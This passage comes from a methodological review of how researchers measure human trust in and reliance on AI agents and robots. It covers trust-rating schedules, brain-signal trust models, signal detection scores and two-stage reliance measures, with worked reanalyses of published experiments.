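A single question is useful because experimenters can ask it often. Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, planned to do this in an hour-long search-and-rescue simulation with drones and ground robots. Every 10 minutes, a pop-up asks participants how much they trust each agent, and the whole team, to perform as expected from then on. Participants also fill in an eight-item questionnaire before the mission, halfway through and at the end. The agents are scripted to fail at about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, depending on the condition.

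If participants rate their trust only at the end, one who lost trust at minute 10 and regained it would look the same as one who never lost it. The final rating could also be lower after a failure at minute 50 than after the same failure at minute 10, because trust has had less time to recover. An experimenter could mistake this effect of timing for a difference between displays.

One way to summarise repeated ratings is the area under the trust curve. The researcher plots trust against time, joins the points with straight lines and measures the area below them. For each interval, this is the length of the interval multiplied by the average of the ratings at its two ends:

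area = sum of (time between ratings) × (earlier rating + later rating) / 2

Dividing the area by the total time gives the average level of trust over the session. Here are three invented operators who rate an agent from 1 to 7 every 10 minutes:

| Operator | 0 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | Area | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 4.5 |
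| B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 135 | 3.4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 180 | 4.5 |

All three end at 5. The area shows that B trusted the agent much less than A over the whole session, but it cannot distinguish A, whose trust rose and stayed up, from C, whose trust fell by half after minute 10 and then partly recovered. A paper that reports the area should also print the curve.

The area also depends on each person's first rating, so a researcher interested in change can subtract that rating from all of the person's ratings before calculating the area. A larger area isn't necessarily better. B may have lost trust because the agent made most of its mistakes around minute 20.

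Frequent ratings repeatedly interrupt the task and remind operators that their trust is being studied. When ratings are further apart, a straight line drawn between them is more of a guess. If they are 10 minutes apart, they could miss a loss of trust that lasted only five minutes.

### Before and after a surprise

An experiment with a four-legged robot shows the value of well-timed ratings. In *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues had 82 participants follow a simulated robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot took the planned route across a bridge. During the mission, it left that route because the riverbed had dried up, which participants could not yet see. In the high-transparency condition, the robot gave spoken updates and explained the change. In the low-transparency condition, it changed route without saying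 anything.

The simulation paused four times in each mission while participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on 11 items, each scored from 1 to 7. In the actual mission, they gave ratings before and after the robot changed course, then shortly before and after they learned the outcome. Half of the participants read that they had arrived early, and the other half read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

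Before the change of course, average trust was 5.1, and the displays made no significant difference. Immediately afterwards, trust was about 5.2 with the explanation and 4.0 without it, judging from the published averages. By the last rating, the gap had narrowed from 1.2 points to 0.8. Averaged over all four ratings, trust was 5.1 with high transparency and 4.3 with low. The sequence of ratings links this difference to the robot's unexpected change of course, whereas the overall average alone would suggest that people simply like a talking robot more.

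The mission's outcome had an even larger effect. At the last rating, participants whose mission succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those whose mission failed. Kox and colleagues found no sign that transparency changed this effect. If the two effects add up, participants with a silent but successful robot ended at about 4.9, and those with a talkative but unsuccessful one at about 4.1. Just after the change of course, trust in the silent robot had been more than a point lower than in the talkative one. The final difference between these two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.138), so an experimenter with only the last rating might have concluded that they had trusted the robot about equally throughout.

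The early ratings also showed that the success and failure groups differed in how benevolent they thought the robot was before anyone knew the outcome. This was presumably due to chance in the random assignment. With only a final rating, the researchers could have mistaken the whole difference in benevolence for an effect of the outcome.

Kox and colleagues describe the explanation as a buffer that prevented a loss of trust. Even if it did, the trust was not necessarily well calibrated. Participants heard the same confident explanation whether the new route was about to succeed or fail, and in the failure condition the riverbed had not fully dried. They also had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have led them to follow a bad plan.

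The high-transparency robot differed both in having a voice and in giving reasons. Kox and colleagues point out that its routine updates did not affect trust during training, which suggests that the voice alone was not responsible. A robot that spoke without explaining its change of course would have tested this more directly.

### Blood oxygen in the brain

Physiological measures could provide a continuous record without asking participants any questions. Eloy and colleagues used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a cap shines infrared light through the scalp and records how much returns. Changes in that amount indicate changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which follow activity in nearby brain cells. The equipment weighs little enough to wear at a desk, but the infrared light reaches only the outer layers of the brain, and the blood response takes several seconds.

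Measurements of brain activity show where the brain is working, but researchers must still infer that the work is related to trust. Eloy and colleagues found that when the agent gave no explanations, participants had more activity in parts of the brain associated with mental effort and less in an area associated with judging other people's intentions. They suggest that without explanations, participants worked harder to assess the agent's advice themselves. This is plausible, although participants did not report significantly more mental effort in that condition.

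The evidence for an effect of the agent's reliability is much weaker. Only one of 42 measurement channels showed a significant difference in oxygenated blood between the more and less reliable agent, and none did for deoxygenated blood. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about two of 42 channels would show a significant difference by chance.

The researchers then looked at individual decisions. They compared the 15 seconds before a participant moved one of the agent's pins with similar periods in which the pin stayed where it was. They called the first distrust and the second trust. When the agent gave explanations, the area associated with judging others was more active before a participant moved a pin (p = 0.01).

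Eloy and colleagues take this as a sign that fNIRS could predict whether someone will trust the agent. But they compared averages and did not train a model to classify new decisions. Two averages can differ reliably even when the individual cases overlap too much for useful prediction. The extra activity could also come from planning the move, since moving a pin means choosing a new place for it and preparing to use the mouse, while accepting it requires no action.

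Labeling a moved pin "distrust" is also questionable, because a participant might trust the agent in general and still move a pin because a partner suggested a better spot. In this experiment, transparency and reliability both affected the trust ratings but had no significant effect on how many pins participants left in place. A model trained to predict moved pins from brain signals would therefore measure something different from one trained to predict the ratings.

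### Brain signals trained on trust ratings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp. It responds much faster than fNIRS but locates brain activity less precisely. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (2025), Bales, Hayman and colleagues recorded 62 channels while ten students supervised a simulated robot arm on the International Space Station. The arm placed coloured cubes on a rack with either 90 or 30 per cent accuracy, and the students did not know which to expect.

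The students could move a slider between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust) whenever they wanted, and each made between 66 and 281 reports. For each student, the researchers built two kinds of model to estimate the slider position from the EEG. The first used signal strength in different brain regions, and the second used how the signals from different regions rose and fell together. The researchers expected the second kind to work better.

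The researchers trained each model on 90 per cent of a student's reports, tested it on the remaining 10 per cent, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Models based on connections between regions usually made smaller errors than models based on signal strength. With the most successful set of regions, their errors were smaller for all ten students, though for one the difference was only 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1.

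The largest improvement, 0.523, was over a poor model. The signal-strength model for that student must have had a typical error of at least 0.523, so always guessing 0.5 would have been more accurate. Each model also used 30 features, which is a lot for the student who made only 66 reports. Because the splits were random, reports from the same few minutes could end up in both the training and test data. A harder test would be to train the model on one session and use it to predict trust in another.

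Even a model that predicted the slider ratings perfectly would reproduce their errors. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, list social desirability among the weaknesses of self-reports, meaning that people give answers they think will make a good impression. If a student politely reports 0.8 while feeling closer to 0.5, the model treats 0.8 as correct. An accurate EEG model might let operators work without stopping to give ratings, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the ratings it learned from were honest.

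People also use the slider differently. The students' median ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.74, although everyone saw roughly the same number of correct and incorrect placements. Bales and colleagues do not claim that ratings are comparable between people, so they built a separate model for each student. An estimate of 0.7 may be high for one student and ordinary for another, so it cannot show by itself that an operator trusts an agent too much.

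The same problem arises with heart and skin measures. Ficke and colleagues plan to record heart activity and skin conductance in their search-and-rescue simulation. To validate these and several behavioural measures, they will check whether the measures correlate with the trust questionnaire and the single question, and whether they track something other than trust, such as team cohesion. If a measure does not correlate with the ratings, they will not know whether the measure or the ratings are at fault.

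It would help to test the ratings themselves before using them as the target for a physiological model. Hartzler, a research scientist at the defence company CAE USA, reports on a real-time trust rating intended for comparison with physiological signals. When participants reported high trust, they more often verified and rejected information in ways that indicate high trust. That agreement makes the rating a better target, though the model would still inherit any error that the rating and the behaviour share. Researchers could also test such a model against scripted changes. In the robot-arm experiment, for example, they could check whether the estimated trust falls after a run of misplaced cubes even when the student does not move the slider.

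## Accepting and rejecting the agent's advice

Reliance is easier to record than trust, since every response is logged and falls into one of the four cells. It is less obvious how to turn the four counts into a score, or what the score means.

### The agreement rate

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that the operator accepts. Suppose an agent makes 18 recommendations, of which 12 are correct, and four invented operators respond like this:

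| Operator | Correct advice accepted (of 12) | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| Ben | 11 | 2 | 72% | 83% |
| Cara | 8 | 5 | 72% | 50% |
| Dan | 8 | 4 | 67% | 56% |

Ana agrees with the agent most often, but Ben makes more correct decisions than she does. Cara agrees exactly as often as Ben but gets only half of her decisions right. Dan accepts two thirds of the advice whether it is right or wrong, and he would have made more correct decisions by accepting all of it. His agreement rate can still look like good calibration because it equals the agent's actual reliability.

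The agreement rate fails because it adds together two things that should move in opposite directions. The correct acceptance rate, H, is the proportion of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and it should be high. The incorrect acceptance rate, F, is the proportion of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and it should be low. If p is the agent's reliability, then:

agreement rate = pH + (1 − p)F

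share of correct decisions = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The share of correct decisions is a better score, but it is still high for an operator who accepts everything from a reliable agent. Reporting H alongside the correct rejection rate, 1 − F, is therefore more informative. Ben has an H of 92 per cent and a correct rejection rate of 67 per cent, while Ana's figures are 100 and 0 per cent.

Some papers give only the agreement rate and the share of correct decisions. If they also give p, a reader can work back to the two rates:

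H = (agreement rate + share correct − (1 − p)) / 2p

F = ½ × (1 + (agreement rate − share correct) / (1 − p))

For Ben, H is (0.722 + 0.833 − 0.333) / 1.333, or 0.917, which is 11 out of 12.

An experimenter who measures both rates may still be unsure whether a display has helped. Suppose a new display raises Ben's correct rejection rate from 67 to 83 per cent and lowers his correct acceptance rate from 92 to 75 per cent. He may have become better at spotting the agent's mistakes, or just more suspicious of all its advice.

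### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that the operator forms an overall impression of how sound each recommendation is and accepts the recommendation if that impression is above some threshold. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average, but the operator sometimes misreads the map or overlooks a message, so some incorrect recommendations seem sounder than some correct ones.

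*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the usual version of signal detection theory to people who receive advice from an AI system. It assumes that the impressions left by correct and by wrong advice follow two normal distributions of equal width. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of these distributions in standard deviations. If zero lies halfway between the centres, correct advice is centred on d'/2 and wrong advice on −d'/2. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold for accepting advice.

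The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The centre of the curve for correct advice is d'/2 − c above the threshold, and the centre of the curve for wrong advice is −d'/2 − c above it. This gives two equations:

z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

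d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For Ben, z(11/12) is 1.38 and z(2/6) is −0.43, so his d' is 1.81 and his c is −0.48. An operator with a d' of 0, such as Dan, accepts right and wrong advice equally often. If Ben's threshold were at the midpoint and nothing else changed, he would accept 82 per cent of the correct advice and reject 82 per cent of the wrong advice. His negative c means that his actual threshold is below the midpoint, so he leans towards acceptance.

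With the new display, Ben's d' is 1.64 and his c is +0.15. He has become more suspicious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. An experimenter who looked only at his correct rejections would have concluded that the display helped him.

A negative c is not necessarily a fault. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. It also depends on how often each kind of case occurs, so a person should be readier to report a signal after an automated system has raised an alert. For accepting advice, if a correct decision costs nothing, the best threshold is:

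best c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of incorrect acceptance / cost of incorrect rejection)] / d'

If both errors are equally serious and the agent is right two thirds of the time, the best c for someone with Ben's sensitivity is −0.38, close to his actual −0.48. If accepting a bad route is instead twice as serious as rejecting a good one, the best c is 0 and Ben accepts too readily. Calling an operator over-reliant based on c therefore requires a judgment about how serious each error is, and many laboratory tasks leave that vague.

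Some researchers report bias as β instead. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people judged whether images showed a hazard, uses a formula equivalent to β = exp(c × d'). A β below 1 means the person leans towards answering "yes", which here would mean accepting the agent's advice, and Ben's β is 0.42. Because β depends on d' as well as c, two operators with the same threshold c can have different values of β if one is better at telling good advice from bad.

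All these scores are based on the assumption that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, a change of threshold alone can change d'. An experimenter cannot check this from a single pair of rates, but could do so by asking operators how confident they are in each response. The scores also require a record of what the operator accepted. For one data set without such a record, *Beyond AI advice* had to infer acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a group who did not.

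### Operators who never make one kind of error

The formulas don't work for Ana. She accepted everything, so both her rates are 1, and z(1) is infinite. A rate of 0 causes the same problem. Short experiments produce many rates of 0 or 1, and researchers use two common corrections.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which scored how well people told AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. Ana's 12 out of 12 becomes 12.5 out of 13. The hazard study instead replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, and leaves all other rates alone. Applied to the example, the two corrections give these values of d':

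| Operator | Add 0.5 and 1 to every count | Replace only 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who accepts everything | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Ben | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| An operator who makes no errors | 3.23 | 3.11 |

Ana never distinguished good advice from bad, but both corrections give her a positive d'. She saw 12 correct recommendations and only 6 wrong ones, so the corrections lower her acceptance rate more for the wrong ones. Adding amounts in proportion to the number of trials of each kind would solve the problem. For example, we could add ⅔ to her 12 acceptances of correct recommendations and 1⅓ to the 12 trials, and add ⅓ to her 6 acceptances of wrong recommendations and ⅔ to the 6 trials. Both rates would then be 0.95 and her d' would be 0.

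A perfect operator's d' depends on the length of the experiment. With 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total would give a d' of 4.55 rather than 3.23, although neither operator made a mistake. Researchers should report which correction they used, and readers should be careful when comparing d' between short and long experiments.

### The convoy experiments

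Wright and colleagues reported their 2017 convoy experiments in enough detail to apply these scores. In Experiment 1, each of 60 participants supervised a convoy of one crewed and two unmanned vehicles through three simulated missions of about half an hour each. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, and messages from a commander confirmed that a hazard was real or reported that it had cleared. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation.

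In each of the three missions, an agent called RoboLeader made six suggestions to leave the planned route, and the participant had to accept or reject each one. Four of the six suggestions were correct and two were wrong.

Wright and colleagues assigned 20 participants to each of three displays. The first showed only the agent's suggestion, the second also showed the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third showed the suggestion, the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information.

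Experiment 2 used the same procedure with 60 new participants, but the map also showed hazards on the alternative route. The two displays that included reasons listed every hazard and how heavily the agent had weighted it.

The error counts below are averages from the report. The rates, d' and c follow from those averages.

| Experiment and display | Incorrect acceptances (of 6) | Incorrect rejections (of 12) | Correct acceptance rate | Correct rejection rate | d' | c |
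|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 93% | 46% | 1.37 | −0.79 |
| 1, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 91% | 81% | 2.21 | −0.23 |
| 1, with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 94% | 56% | 1.68 | −0.69 |
| 2, suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 69% | 83% | 1.46 | +0.24 |
| 2, with reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 68% | 85% | 1.51 | +0.28 |
| 2, with reasons and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 74% | 75% | 1.32 | +0.01 |

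In Experiment 1, giving the reason cut incorrect acceptances by about two thirds (p = 0.001) but did not significantly change incorrect rejections. The rise in d' suggests that participants became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as less inclined to accept. Adding the age of the information undid much of the improvement, and participants made significantly more incorrect acceptances than with the reason alone (p = 0.016).

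The effect is smaller in the total number of correct decisions, which averaged 14.1 out of 18 with the suggestion only and 15.7 with the reason (p = 0.053), a gain of 9 percentage points. The correct rejection rate rose by 35 points, but wrong suggestions made up only a third of the trials, and accuracy fell slightly when the suggestion was correct.

In Experiment 2, incorrect acceptances were rare with every display and did not differ significantly between displays. Participants who saw only the suggestion rejected 83 per cent of the wrong ones, so adding reasons could not help much. They also rejected far more of the correct suggestions than participants in Experiment 1. Among those who saw only the suggestion, the agreement rate was 80 per cent in Experiment 1 and 51 per cent in Experiment 2.

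Wright and colleagues at first treat the fall in incorrect acceptances between the experiments as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. However, the signal detection scores suggest that participants in Experiment 2 rejected more suggestions of every kind, without becoming much better at picking out the wrong ones. For the suggestion-only display, d' hardly changed (1.37 and 1.46), while c moved from −0.79 to +0.24.

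In the report's discussion, Wright and colleagues similarly concede that the low number of incorrect acceptances in Experiment 2 is not very informative on its own. Participants received one piece of information about the planned route and two about the alternative, which gave them "more reasons to reject than accept". The researchers calculated d' and β only for the task of spotting threats on the camera feeds, so a reader who finds a d' in a transparency paper should check which task it describes.

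The scores in the table come from group averages. It would be better to calculate d' for each person and then average the results, because pooling responses from people who use very different thresholds usually makes the group look less sensitive than its members are.

Individual scores would not have been easy to calculate either. In Experiment 1, 33 of the 60 participants accepted every correct suggestion, 17 accepted none of the wrong suggestions, and 8 accepted all of the wrong ones. Most participants would have needed a correction for acceptance rates of 0% or 100%, so the choice of correction could have influenced the result.

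Group scores near the extremes are also sensitive to small differences in the data. Later in the report, the average number of incorrect rejections for the display with reason and age is 0.34 rather than 0.75, which would raise d' from 1.68 to 2.05. An average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05, so neither 0.34 nor the 1.14 incorrect acceptances in the table above can be a plain average of the participants' counts. Wright and colleagues may have adjusted some extreme scores. The order of the three displays is the same with either set of figures.

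### Complacency, distrust or a mistake

Wright and colleagues measure complacent behaviour by counting incorrect acceptances. They treat incorrect rejections as a sign of "low trust and/or poor SA" (situation awareness), but then describe higher counts as more distrustful behaviour. The counts are not enough to support either reading.

One problem is that the instructions in Experiment 1 made it sensible to accept every suggestion, if the convoy's safety was all that mattered. Participants knew nothing about the hazards on the alternative route, but the experimenters had told them that it was at least as safe as the planned one. A participant who missed the message that a hazard had cleared, or wasn't sure of it, lost nothing in safety by taking the detour, yet the experimenters scored that decision as complacent.

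The report also describes performance with the suggestion-only display as "no better than chance", because half of these participants accepted at most three of the six wrong suggestions and half accepted more. But these participants accepted 93 per cent of the correct suggestions and 54 per cent of the wrong ones, whereas someone responding by chance would accept both equally often.

The participants did not respond to the wrong suggestions at random. If all 20 had decided by tossing a coin, about 0.3 people would be expected to accept all six wrong suggestions, but 6 people did. The average of 3.25 combines people who accepted every wrong suggestion with people who accepted few. Some of those who accepted all six may have been complacent in the ordinary sense, but others may have chosen what they thought was the safer option.

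Participants may also have wrongly accepted the agent's advice with the third display because Wright and colleagues told them that the extra figure was the age of the agent's information, but not how to use it. A participant might reasonably think that a report from an hour ago outweighed the commander's message, or might not know what to make of a report from six hours ago. Either could lead to a wrong decision after careful thought. Wright and colleagues looked at decision times to help separate complacency from simple errors, but decision time is only an indirect measure of how carefully someone has thought.

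The participants' personal characteristics offer a better test. Before the missions, participants filled in a questionnaire on attitudes to automation that is meant to measure their potential for complacency. If high scorers defer to machines, they should accept more suggestions, right or wrong, and so make more incorrect acceptances and fewer incorrect rejections. In Experiment 2, high scorers made more errors of both kinds, which looks like lower sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to accept. Participants with a smaller working memory also accepted more wrong suggestions, which again suggests difficulty with the task.

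These links are modest, however. The complacency score accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in incorrect rejections, and in Experiment 1 it had no significant relationship with correct rejections. The links suggest that the error counts partly measure ability, though some participants may still have been complacent.

Poor situation awareness does not fully explain the incorrect rejections either. They rose sharply from Experiment 1 to Experiment 2 with both the suggestion-only display and the display with reasons and age, even though participants using these displays did better on questions about their understanding of events in Experiment 2. The extra reasons to reject are a more likely cause, and Wright and colleagues favour this explanation over distrust.

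A more direct method would be to ask participants, just after some decisions, whether they believed the original route was safe. A participant who knew that the hazard had cleared and still accepted the detour was deferring to the agent or being cautious, while one who had missed the commander's message was acting on outdated information. The log records an incorrect acceptance in both cases, but a designer would need to fix a different problem in each.

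### Too few wrong recommendations

The correct rejection rate is often the result that matters most, because it measures whether operators catch the agent's mistakes. It is also the least precise, because a reasonably good agent makes few mistakes. Ben rejected 4 of 6 wrong recommendations, or 67 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a margin of error around a proportion, shows how little this reveals about his long-run rate. For an observed proportion q from n trials, the 95 per cent interval is:

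[q + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n + 1.96²/4n²)] / (1 + 1.96²/n)

With q = 4/6 and n = 6, this runs from 30 to 90 per cent. Ben may miss most of the agent's mistakes or catch nearly all of them. The interval narrows slowly as the number of wrong recommendations grows:

| Wrong recommendations | Correct rejections | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | 30% to 90% |
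| 25 | 17 | 68% | 48% to 83% |
| 100 | 67 | 67% | 57% to 75% |

Ben's signal detection scores are no more precise. A rough 95 per cent interval for his d' runs from about 0.4 to 3.3, and for his c from about −1.2 to +0.3. With only six wrong recommendations, we cannot tell whether he leans towards accepting or rejecting the agent's advice.

The top row of the table matches the experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Mercado and colleagues gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. For each mission, the agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup. In three of the eight, it was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant's correct rejection rate for a display could therefore only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

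Mercado and colleagues found that operators' performance rose with the level of transparency. Every participant used all three displays, so differences in ability between people could not produce this result. But participants saw three wrong recommendations per display, which is far too few to show which individuals benefited. In a 2017 review of this and other early experiments, Bhaskara concluded that explaining an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, although further information sometimes made it worse. Some of the evidence that further information can worsen performance comes from the convoy experiments, in which each participant had six chances to catch an error.

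The 2024 Australian vehicle experiment had 25 wrong recommendations per display, which is still too few to estimate one operator's rejection rate precisely. An operator who rejected 17 of the 25 could have a long-run rate of rejecting wrong recommendations anywhere from about a half to more than four fifths.

Averaging over a group reduces the uncertainty, but by less than it would if every trial were independent. In Experiment 1 of the convoy study, the 20 participants who saw only the suggestion faced 120 wrong suggestions between them and accepted 65. Treating these as 120 independent trials gives a 95 per cent interval for the incorrect acceptance rate of about 45 to 63 per cent. The report's interval is based on differences between the participants and is equivalent to 36 to 72 per cent. It is twice as wide because someone who accepts one wrong suggestion is likely to accept the next.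 Pooling a group's trials can therefore make a difference between two displays look much more certain than it is.

Sorting people by their scores can misclassify them when the scores rest on only six wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues divided participants into those who accepted at most three wrong suggestions and those who accepted at least four. Someone who accepts 40 per cent of wrong suggestions in the long run has an 18 per cent chance of ending up in the second group. A perfect score is also weak evidence that an operator catches every mistake, because one who catches 80 per cent of mistakes has a 26 per cent chance of catching all six.

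An experimenter who wants more wrong recommendations can make the agent less reliable or the experiment longer. Operators may learn to distrust a less reliable agent, so they may not behave as they would with a better one. A longer experiment takes more of each operator's time. Measuring one operator's correct rejection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations. With one recommendation per mission, that means 400 missions if the agent is right 75 per cent of the time and 1,000 if it is right 90 per cent of the time. At the convoy experiments' pace of two wrong suggestions per half-hour mission, collecting 100 would take 25 hours per person.

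## Separating reliance from the operator's own skill

An operator who accepts a correct recommendation may have worked out the same answer alone. The agent made a difference only if the operator changed their mind, which acceptance rates don't measure. Longer experiments would make those rates more precise but would not solve this problem.

An operator can appear fairly good at telling good advice from bad without reading any of it. Suppose she covers the agent's window, chooses vehicles from the map and gets 70 per cent of missions right. If her mistakes are independent of the agent's, she will pick the recommended vehicle in 70 per cent of the missions where the agent is right, and the other vehicle in 70 per cent of the missions where it is wrong. Her correct acceptance and correct rejection rates will therefore both be 70 per cent, which gives a d' of about 1.05.

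Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual acceptance rates for this reason in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They add that it matters ethically whether wrong advice persuaded someone to drop the right answer or whether the person could not have solved the problem anyway.

### Deciding twice

Their remedy is a two-stage design borrowed from research on how people use others' advice. The operator first studies the case without the agent and gives an answer. The agent then shows its recommendation, with any explanation being tested, and the operator keeps or changes the first answer. In the vehicle task, the operator would choose a vehicle from the map, see the Recommender's Plan A, and then confirm or revise the choice.

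The simplest score for this design is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the agent's answer. It excludes trials where the two agreed from the start, but it does not distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

If the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far the operator moved towards the agent's figure:

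weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an operator expects a journey to take 20 minutes, sees the agent's estimate of 12 and settles on 14, they have moved 6 of the 8 minutes towards the agent's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the operator's first estimate equals the advice. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every operator moved halfway to the agent's estimate or that half adopted it and the rest ignored it. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not depend on the true value, so it would still be 0.75 if the journey took 19 minutes and moving to 14 was a mistake.

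Schemmer and colleagues instead propose two scores that do depend on who was right:

relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers corrected after right advice / all initially wrong answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = initially right answers kept despite wrong advice / all initially right answers followed by wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on each. They exclude trials where the operator's first answer matched the agent's advice. If the operator keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the agent or on themselves. If the operator abandons the shared answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

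### One hundred trials

In a hypothetical experiment, an operator gets 70 of 100 two-option trials right alone, and the agent gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so both are right in 56 trials (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), and the same method gives the other combinations. The operator never changes an answer when the agent agrees with it.

| First answer | Advice | Trials | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
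| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **81** |

When the two disagreed, the operator switched to the agent's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where the agent was right and in 7 of the 14 where it was wrong. The switch fraction is therefore 25/38, or 66 per cent. Relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 7/14, or 0.50, because the operator kept their own answer in the other 7 cases where the agent was wrong.

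The final accuracy of 81 per cent is 11 points higher than the operator's alone but only one point higher than the agent's alone. An operator who chose the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would score 94 per cent, because in the other 6 trials both the operator and the agent started with the wrong answer.

The same operator looks different when judged by ordinary acceptance rates. The correct acceptance rate is 92.5 per cent (74 of 80 trials with correct advice), but in 56 of those 74 trials the operator already had the right answer before seeing the advice. The correct rejection rate is only 35 per cent (7 of 20 trials with incorrect advice), but in 6 of the 13 incorrect acceptances the operator had already made the same mistake.

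If h is the operator's accuracy alone and a is the agent's, then under the same assumptions:

final accuracy = ha + (1 − h)a × (relative AI reliance) + h(1 − a) × (relative self-reliance)

In this example, raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 adds 2.4 correct trials, while lowering relative self-reliance by 0.1 removes 1.4. A display that only made the operator follow the agent more often could therefore improve accuracy without helping the operator recognise any mistakes.

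Adding the two scores gives a quick check for this. The sum is 1 for any operator who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, including one who always switches (scores of 1 and 0) or never does (0 and 1). The operator in the table has a sum of 1.25, which indicates some ability to tell when the agent is right.

The scores still depend partly on skill. An operator who is right 90 per cent of the time alone would make only 8 initial errors for the agent to correct, probably on the hardest trials. This operator's relative AI reliance would therefore be measured on different cases from a weaker operator's. The scores are also based on fewer trials than the acceptance rates. For 7 out of 14, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 27 to 73 per cent.

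### Scores from real experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores in an online experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The agent classified 86 per cent of reviews correctly in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews of which it classified half correctly. One group saw only the agent's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict.

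| Display | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

By this calculation, when participants who saw only the verdict disagreed with the agent, they switched about 30 per cent of the time if it was right and 28 per cent if it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers in both cases, which suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice. The researchers take the 71.9 per cent as a sign that they could.

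The highlighting raised relative AI reliance by 9 points (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that participants were not just following the agent more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But it did fall slightly, and a nonsignificant fall is only weak evidence of no real decline. The sum of the two scores is a better test. It rose by about 7 points, and the published test results imply a standard error of roughly 6 if the scores vary independently. The highlighting may have helped people judge the advice, but this experiment can't establish that.

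The experiment also provides little information about individuals. On their own, participants were right a little over half the time, and each received 8 correct and 8 wrong verdicts from the agent. If their errors were unrelated to the agent's, each of a person's two scores was based on about four trials.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the first difference and from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the second. These results would be expected if examples made people more willing to follow the agent, whether it was right or wrong. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have made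 the examples look like an improvement.

A single overall score can hide whether explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested AI advice based on several kinds of data, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387 in one of the tests). The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

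### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

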